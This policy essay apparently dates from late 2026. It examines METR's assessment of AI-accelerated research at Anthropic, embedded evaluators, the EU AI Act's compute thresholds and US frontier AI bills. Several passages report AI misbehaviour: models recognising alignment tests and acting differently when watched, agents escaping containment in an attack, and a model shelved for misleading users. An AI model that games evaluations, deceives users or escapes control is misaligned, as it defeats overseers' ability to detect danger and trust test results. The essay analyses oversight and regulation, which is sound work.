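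The main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Anthropic adapted it from an index by the research organisation Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's staff reached "about twice" through a broader judgement, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval allows for noise in the scores but not for a poor choice of index or baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal year in the example brought 12 points instead of 10, the multiple would fall from 1.9 to about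 1.6. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, since the index has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

Access to unreleased models gave METR stronger evidence of acceleration than it could have obtained by testing only released products. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

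METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers that number very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't mean an equal gain for the company. For example, if writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

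METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the survey was small and poorly framed. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way. These two reviews are good evidence for outside checks, since Anthropic publishes more about its risks than the law requires and still described them inaccurately. METR's researchers also had to revise their own views, because they had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

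### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say when they depended on removed material. METR admits that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were withheld because they are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because a careless rival could use a list of the methods that worked. But Anthropic was also two weeks from listing its shares, and a reader cannot tell whether a particular cut protected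 the public or the company.

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this forecast, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic removed the analysis behind the forecast. This cut matters more than the others because lawmakers who want to know how quickly their rules will go out of date can't see METR's reasoning.

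Letting a regulator or a congressional committee read the full report in confidence could fix part of this without giving rivals a roadmap, provided nobody leaked it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the report, and Democratic committee chairs will be able to do so from January. Full access would still not settle everything, because METR admits that much of the removed evidence has several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to combine them (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text).

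### Computing power as a rival explanation

Some critics attribute the acceleration more to money than to AI. Dean Ball, the policy analyst who criticised the June executive order and now works at OpenAI, describes the debate in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, complained that the cuts left the study insufficiently rigorous, or that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

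METR partly answers this by saying it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the simplest alternative explanation. Ball replies that training is only one use of computing. Anthropic's software engineering, experiment design and data analysis rely on inference compute, the computing used to run a finished model, and every frontier developer has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period.

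Ball's point changes the meaning of METR's finding more than it contradicts it. An AI agent uses inference compute when it writes research code, so more help from AI means more spending on inference. The acceleration can be real and still depend on how much computing Anthropic can buy. That would make it less explosive than a process that could sustain itself without extra spending, although the company does not seem close to that limit. ENTER.CO's *Anthropic* reports that the company has purchase commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing capacity. A useful test would compare progress with all the computing Anthropic uses, including inference. METR had data on agent spending, but the public cannot repeat the comparison. Legal thresholds that count only training compute would also miss this kind of growth.

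Another possible explanation is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to these models. However, developers began releasing them in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they may explain why progress was already fast by October 2025 but do not easily explain why it then sped up again.

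Ball also asks who specifies the "well-specified tasks" and suspects that human researchers usually do. METR's interviewees also said that AI mostly assists people and seldom contributes on its own. Ball calls this weak recursion, in which a technology helps make better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. Under strong recursion, an AI system would plan and build its successor by itself. He wants laws to keep humans in control of AI development, but thinks weak recursion does not justify banning the use of AI in AI research. His employer would lose a great deal from such a ban, but the distinction is still useful because faster progress and loss of control are separate dangers. A company could double its pace while people still made every important decision, or it could lose control without speeding up.

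### Anthropic's own threshold

Three days before METR published, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" its scaling policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. According to ENTER.CO, that definition is double the baseline rate of improvement, with the increase plausibly attributable to AI. The warning was based more on expected models than on existing ones. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, but was still assessing the data.

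Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of 2. The figures are consistent with both her view and the opposing one, because METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. This evidence would not trigger a rule that required proof that the rate had doubled, since the true figure could be 1.5, but it would trigger one that required the company to show that the rate had not doubled, since the figure could also be 2.8.

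The result also depends on how much of the speedup is attributed to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to 1.8 times the baseline, just short of double. Anthropic may not have to calculate this so strictly, given the word "plausibly." A law with a similar threshold would have to define the baseline, the burden of proof and the method of attribution in advance, or the developer could choose whichever interpretation suited it.

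Anthropic has a large stake in the reading. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the original October filing to mean that self-improving AI is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If the threshold were crossed, Anthropic would look for ambitious and perhaps unconventional ways to improve security and would closely monitor all its internal activity, according to ENTER.CO. Crossing it would not require a general pause, but Anthropic voluntarily went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*.

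In the same filing, Anthropic says that in the past it failed to notice or appreciate a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Companies list risks generously in an S-1 to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the general warning is weaker evidence than a finding would be. But the statement about the past is specific, and it means that a release limit triggered by the speed of research could take effect late even at a company that was watching for acceleration.

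### Embedded evaluators

An outside team working inside the company might notice problems sooner. In September Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues.

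McCandlish says the acceleration study began earlier and is separate from this arrangement. The two have very different publication terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of outside assessment, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval and get more information than SecureBio, a biosafety organisation at the lowest level. The table compares METR's two arrangements with the lowest level.

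| Arrangement | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's acceleration study | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | METR chose its conclusions; Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff | METR, except for narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
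| SecureBio and others at the lowest level | Enough for a narrow review | Anthropic must give permission |

The embedded team can also say what kind of material Anthropic has removed and whether the team agrees with the removal. If Anthropic keeps to the narrow categories, the team should be able to publish much more than could appear in the acceleration study. The team's first reports will show how broadly Anthropic reads "model architecture". OpenAI's promise will be worth less if OpenAI keeps a general right to approve what its evaluators write.

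Payment creates less of a conflict of interest for METR than for ordinary auditors, because METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for assessing risk. However, METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both, and METR would find the access much harder to replace than money. This gives an evaluator some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even without a threat.

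Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot make them leave. The teams also differ in size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the step but says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. In a later issue of thezvi, Mowshowitz complains that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the developers also want to protect their intellectual property.

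If the law required developers to admit evaluators, evaluators would no longer risk being removed, but few organisations would have METR's experience. A government could fund more evaluators through a levy on the largest developers and assign them itself, so that no company chose or paid its own.

### Tests that models recognise

More access does not help if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test measures what it chooses to do, often by tempting it to break a rule. In METR's *Notes* for November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor describe having AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models increasingly tell the two kinds apart, and often notice that an environment looks fake or that a task is a trap.

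This is worse than ordinary measurement error, which repeated testing can reduce, because a model that recognises an alignment test can pass it every time. If three in eight dangerous models in the earlier worked example recognised the test and behaved well, the test's detection rate would fall from 80% to 50%, and the regulator might not know. A uniform delay would then become the better rule at less than half the previous level of harm.

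Evaluators also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack. If the model writes that it suspects a test, the evaluator can discount the result. But a model may also act on a suspicion it never writes down, and its transcript will then look the same as if it had suspected nothing. A transcript that mentions no suspicion therefore becomes weaker evidence as models get better at spotting tests.

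GPT-6 Astra stayed within bounds in OpenAI's test but not in the UK AI Security Institute's. These conflicting findings are hard to interpret because Astra may have recognised the simulations. If it did, it may have behaved better because it expected testers to be watching, or worse because it thought no real system was at risk.

A model has more difficulty telling that it is being evaluated when the evidence comes from its ordinary work. An embedded evaluator can read logs of what a model did for the company's own engineers, who were not testing it. The acceleration study relied partly on this kind of record, including staff numbers, code and spending. Evaluators can use such records to check whether a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. They still need tests for rare and dangerous abilities, since a company should not wait to see whether its model will attack a power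 grid.

### What this means for each approach

Release limits triggered by evidence are only as reliable as the tests that produce the evidence, and the same is true of an industry-wide rule that requires models to pass a test before release. If every developer must pass the same test, a flaw in it lets through dangerous models from the whole industry at once, whereas separate company tests at least have different flaws. The advantage of a common test is that an outside body can run it, keep the questions secret and replace them when models start to recognise them.

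The two approaches differ more when a result is inconclusive, as METR's was. An evidence-triggered limit normally lets the developer proceed in that case, while a licensing requirement can make it wait. Better access for evaluators would make inconclusive results less common but not eliminate them.

Acceleration affects a fixed waiting period even though the wait does not depend on a test result. At twice the old pace, a six-month wait holds back as much progress as a year's wait used to, which makes it both more protective and more burdensome. Periodic testing becomes less protective because more progress happens between tests. Anthropic moved to assessments every six months in 2024, but at the current pace, about as much progress would occur in six months as occurred in a year then.

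Deep assessments also take too much time and expertise to require of every developer. METR needed 11 weeks for one question at one company, which had volunteered and lent it two of its best-informed researchers. A small developer could not spare such people, and METR could not repeat the exercise at dozens of firms. A workable audit requirement would therefore need a less intensive first check for most developers, with embedded teams only at the few whose models or research are near a dangerous threshold.

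## The EU AI Act's duties above a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already divides developers in roughly this way. It places light duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on those whose models have "systemic risk". A model normally falls into the second group if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whether or not anyone has found it dangerous. The Act is the main industry-wide regime in force, but it is mild, because developers need no licence and face no waiting period before release.

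The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed some of the Act's other rules in July 2026 but did not suspend these duties, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

### The two sets of duties

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties for the provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market:

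- keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Most of these duties are what Casper and colleagues call process rules. The duty to reduce risk could require more, but the Act sets no level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

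Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic-risk models. Under the safety chapter, a signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead only if it judges that its model meets them. This resembles Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, except that the Commission can question the company's judgement and fine it.

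OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta declined, PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must show another adequate way of meeting them. Signing does not guarantee compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only official technical standards create a legal presumption of conformity, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for these models.

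### Calculating the compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the values a model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to calculate how to adjust the model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Usual treatment |
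|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²² | Outside the general-purpose rules |
| 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | The four basic duties |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to have systemic risk |

With this much data, a model crosses the higher threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

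The formula's estimate can be too low or too high. It can be too low because it covers one training run, while the legal total also includes computing for synthetic data and for fine-tuning before release. It can be too high if it counts all the parameters of a model that uses only part of its network for each token, since only the active parameters count. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same data, which is below the threshold.

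A rough estimate of training costs shows which developers would fall below the threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training the 7-billion-parameter model costs about $0.9m and the 400-billion-parameter model about $50m. Training a model with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14m, which most university groups could not afford but a well-funded startup could.

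### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends.

A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to present systemic risk, but the developer can argue that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" presents no such risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The burden of proof is on the developer, so an inconclusive test leaves the heavier duties in place.

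The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of users. The developer can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation could catch a small but dangerous model if someone notices the danger. However, an internal Commission note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items "de-prioritised" for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

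### Modifiers, researchers and small firms

Many European companies adapt other developers' models instead of training their own. Such a company becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original model used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

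A third of the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter model above is 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times less, so the company would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. Its documentation would then have to cover only its own changes. But a company that exceeds the one-third threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

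The one-third rule exempts almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, but it is poorly matched to its purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects a model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model may take very little compute, yet could raise the risk more than months of further training.

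The Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A university group that trains a model and keeps it to itself therefore has none of these duties. If the group publishes the model under a qualifying open-source licence, it is exempt from the two documentation duties but still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so publishing the weights does not reduce their developers' duties.

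The Act's thresholds are based on compute, while some American laws also consider a company's revenue. A startup that trains and sells a 7-billion-parameter model therefore has the same four duties as Google would for a similar model. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the 2026 amendments extended some of the Act's reliefs for small firms to somewhat larger ones, but small developers gain more from staying below 10²⁵ FLOP.

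### The argument over compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for this kind of threshold. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can calculate the amount before the model is tested. Because large training runs are expensive, small developers fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

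A count of operations also leaves less room for argument than a test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic spent years on such tests and still could not say whether some models had passed its thresholds. A Commission spokesperson called the 10²³ criterion "fairly straightforward" for companies to apply, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Outsiders find it harder to apply because companies rarely publish compute figures for proprietary models. The Commission can demand these figures, but the public has to rely on estimates.

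Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models regularly outperform older ones trained with far more compute. She recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using them alongside other measures of risk. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model trained in 2026 with about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP would match one trained in 2023 with 10²⁵, but the Act would presume that only the older model had systemic risk.

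One objection to the threshold is that it counts training compute but not inference compute, and this objection has become stronger as inference compute has grown since 2024. Two customers who pay for different amounts of computing could get very different abilities from the same model, even though its legal status is the same for both.

Compute also gives little information about any particular danger. The dispute over Fable 5 concerned its safeguards, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misled users. Both models were presumably trained with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as were many that caused no trouble. The threshold could subject all of them to the same testing duties, but regulators could not use it to decide which to restrict.

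That is a strong argument against using compute to decide which models a company may release. It is weaker against using compute only to decide who must run tests, since a company can still release a harmless model that crosses the threshold. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, because its developer may never look for the danger.

### Whether to move the threshold

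The European Commission's *Recital 111* states that the Act's compute threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with capability benchmarks. The Commission can make these changes through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the legal text in the Commission's *Article 51*, where the threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP.

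Pressure to change the threshold had been building for a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revision. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026. By April it had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In 2024 only a handful of companies made models above the threshold, according to *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024).

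Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The Commission's 2024 explanation describes systemic-risk models as the most advanced at a given time, or those with an equivalent impact. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as they use more compute. If the aim is to cover every model that could, for example, help an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, and that help is no less dangerous when competing models emerge.

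A single compute threshold cannot both spare small developers and catch efficient models. The EU could keep a low threshold for notification and a short set of tests, then apply the expensive duties according to the results. Small developers would avoid most of the cost, and the Commission would learn about efficient models sooner. The expensive duties would then depend on unreliable tests, but the EU could still impose the full duties on developers above a second, higher threshold, whatever their results.

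### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can request documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 93* then allows the Commission to ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also make a company's own promises binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with turnover below €500 million.

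These powers let the Commission limit a model in response to evidence, in addition to the uniform duties. They are better defined than the American order against Fable 5, because the law names the decision-maker and gives companies procedural rights. But the test for the harshest step, withdrawing or recalling a model, is loose. Article 93 requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate", whereas the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk. The article also sets no time limit.

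The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

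On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents therefore needs a duty to monitor agents, because companies cannot report incidents they have not detected.

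Virkkunen also called outside testing an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires testing but does not mention outside testers, so a company could contest her reading. The Code of Practice does commit its signatories to outside evaluation in many cases.

The larger legal dispute is whether the Act covers the incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. On this reading, the law would apply to a model in testing only after containment had failed. Article 55 offers a basis for wider coverage because it requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development. It is still hard to say whether the Act covers the model that led the July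 attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

Press reports in October described an investigation, but in early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission had announced no fine or recall under these rules. By then, without a European order, OpenAI had paused training, changed its controls and resumed.

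There is also no published measurement of compliance costs. Kinský, in *AI firmy samy žádají bezpečnostní brzdu*, fears that these costs will favour large companies and leave Europe safer but more dependent on American models, though he gives no figures. If the systemic-risk duties cost $1m per model, they would add about 7% to the $14m training run in the earlier example and 0.1% to a run costing $1bn. The AI Office could get actual figures by asking the companies it already questions to report their staff time and testing costs.

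## American frontier laws and small developers

California, New York and the main federal bill all set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At the prices in the earlier EU example, a training run of that size would cost about $140m, which very few start-ups and almost no university groups could pay. Most of these measures also use revenue or spending to decide which developers must meet the more expensive duties. American lawmakers arrived at this design after a stricter bill failed.

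### SB 1047 and its veto

In 2024 California's legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100m to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500m in damage.

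Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people would use a model and applied its strict standards even to a large system's most basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

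Taken literally, Newsom's complaint about small models is an argument for regulating more developers. Most of the bill's opponents wanted the opposite. OpenAI, Google, Meta and start-up investors lobbied against it, and the investors feared for young companies and open models. The later laws didn't extend to small models. Lawmakers kept the 10²⁶ threshold and reduced the duties attached to it, which doesn't answer Newsom's objection but reduces the harm a badly placed threshold can do. Casper and colleagues recommend a similar approach when they favour process rules over substantive ones.

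### The laws that followed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but gives the state no power to block a release. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes further than either.

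| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500m in annual revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties above $500m in annual revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties for "large" and "very large" developers |
| Duties before release | A report on each new model; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework | As in SB 53, but the framework must meet federal minimum requirements |
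| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Audits | None | None | Yearly for large developers; a licensed verifier for very large ones |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Emergency orders by the commerce secretary |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | $1m per violation per day; $10m per day for breaking an emergency order |
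| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In committee |

The Illinois legislature passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026 to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. California went beyond SB 53 in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, when Newsom signed two more laws that created the first state framework for independent AI audits.

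Utah's HB 286 failed even though it was a light bill. It also started at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserved its heaviest duties for developers that earned at least $500m a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House told the majority leader there that it was "categorically opposed".

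Revenue thresholds protect small companies because they reflect what a developer can afford, but they are a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors, but no product on sale and no revenue, could train one of the most capable models in the world. SB 53 would require it to report on each model it released, but not to have a safety framework.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

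Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that they published in June and then split into 11 bills, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By 18 November, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

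The bill combines the two approaches. Every developer above the line has standing duties, and the government may restrict a particular model when there is evidence of extreme danger. The standing duties accumulate over three tiers:

- Any frontier developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. It must also tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.
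- A large frontier developer has had more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI development spending over the past three years. It must also publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an independent auditor each year to check that it did, register with Commerce for a fee, and report regularly on the risks of its internal deployment.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in such spending over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, or IVO, which holds a federal licence.

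The auditor checks whether a company kept its own promises, while the IVO judges whether those promises are good enough. The IVO reports at least every six months and covers internal deployment as well as release. The June draft required every large developer to have an IVO, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill requires one only for very large developers, which saves companies in the middle tier money.

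The bill covers some problems that occur before release. It counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is harmed and the model is not for sale. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the July attack. It might also have had to report the unauthorised message board that its staff noticed in late May, though its lawyers could have argued that this was not a loss of control.

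### The verifiers and their standard

An IVO must decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh. In an invented example, a model with expected benefits of $100bn and a 1% chance of causing a $5tn disaster would pass, because the expected loss is 0.01 × $5tn = $50bn. At a 3% chance, the expected loss would be $150bn and the model would fail. Nobody can currently tell 1% from 3% for such an event, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The standard also allows more risk from a more useful model, even if most of the benefits go to its customers and most of the risk falls on other people.

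The Foundation for American Innovation supports the design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be outdated. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and campaigns for the idea of licensed verifiers, expects competition between IVOs to improve their methods. Competition could also make IVOs lenient, because each developer chooses its own and may prefer one that requires less.

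The bill partly guards against this. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. That gives verifiers a reason to report every weakness they find. But the bill also makes them immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence.

A critical report would not by itself stop anything. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. Commerce's regulations are supposed to set out when corrective action becomes mandatory, but the bill has no penalty specifically for rejecting the IVO's advice. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

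### The emergency power

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal deployment of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1bn in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of behaviour, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or escape from human control. "Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending", so the scope of the power would depend heavily on how a secretary read those words.

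The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with new findings. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

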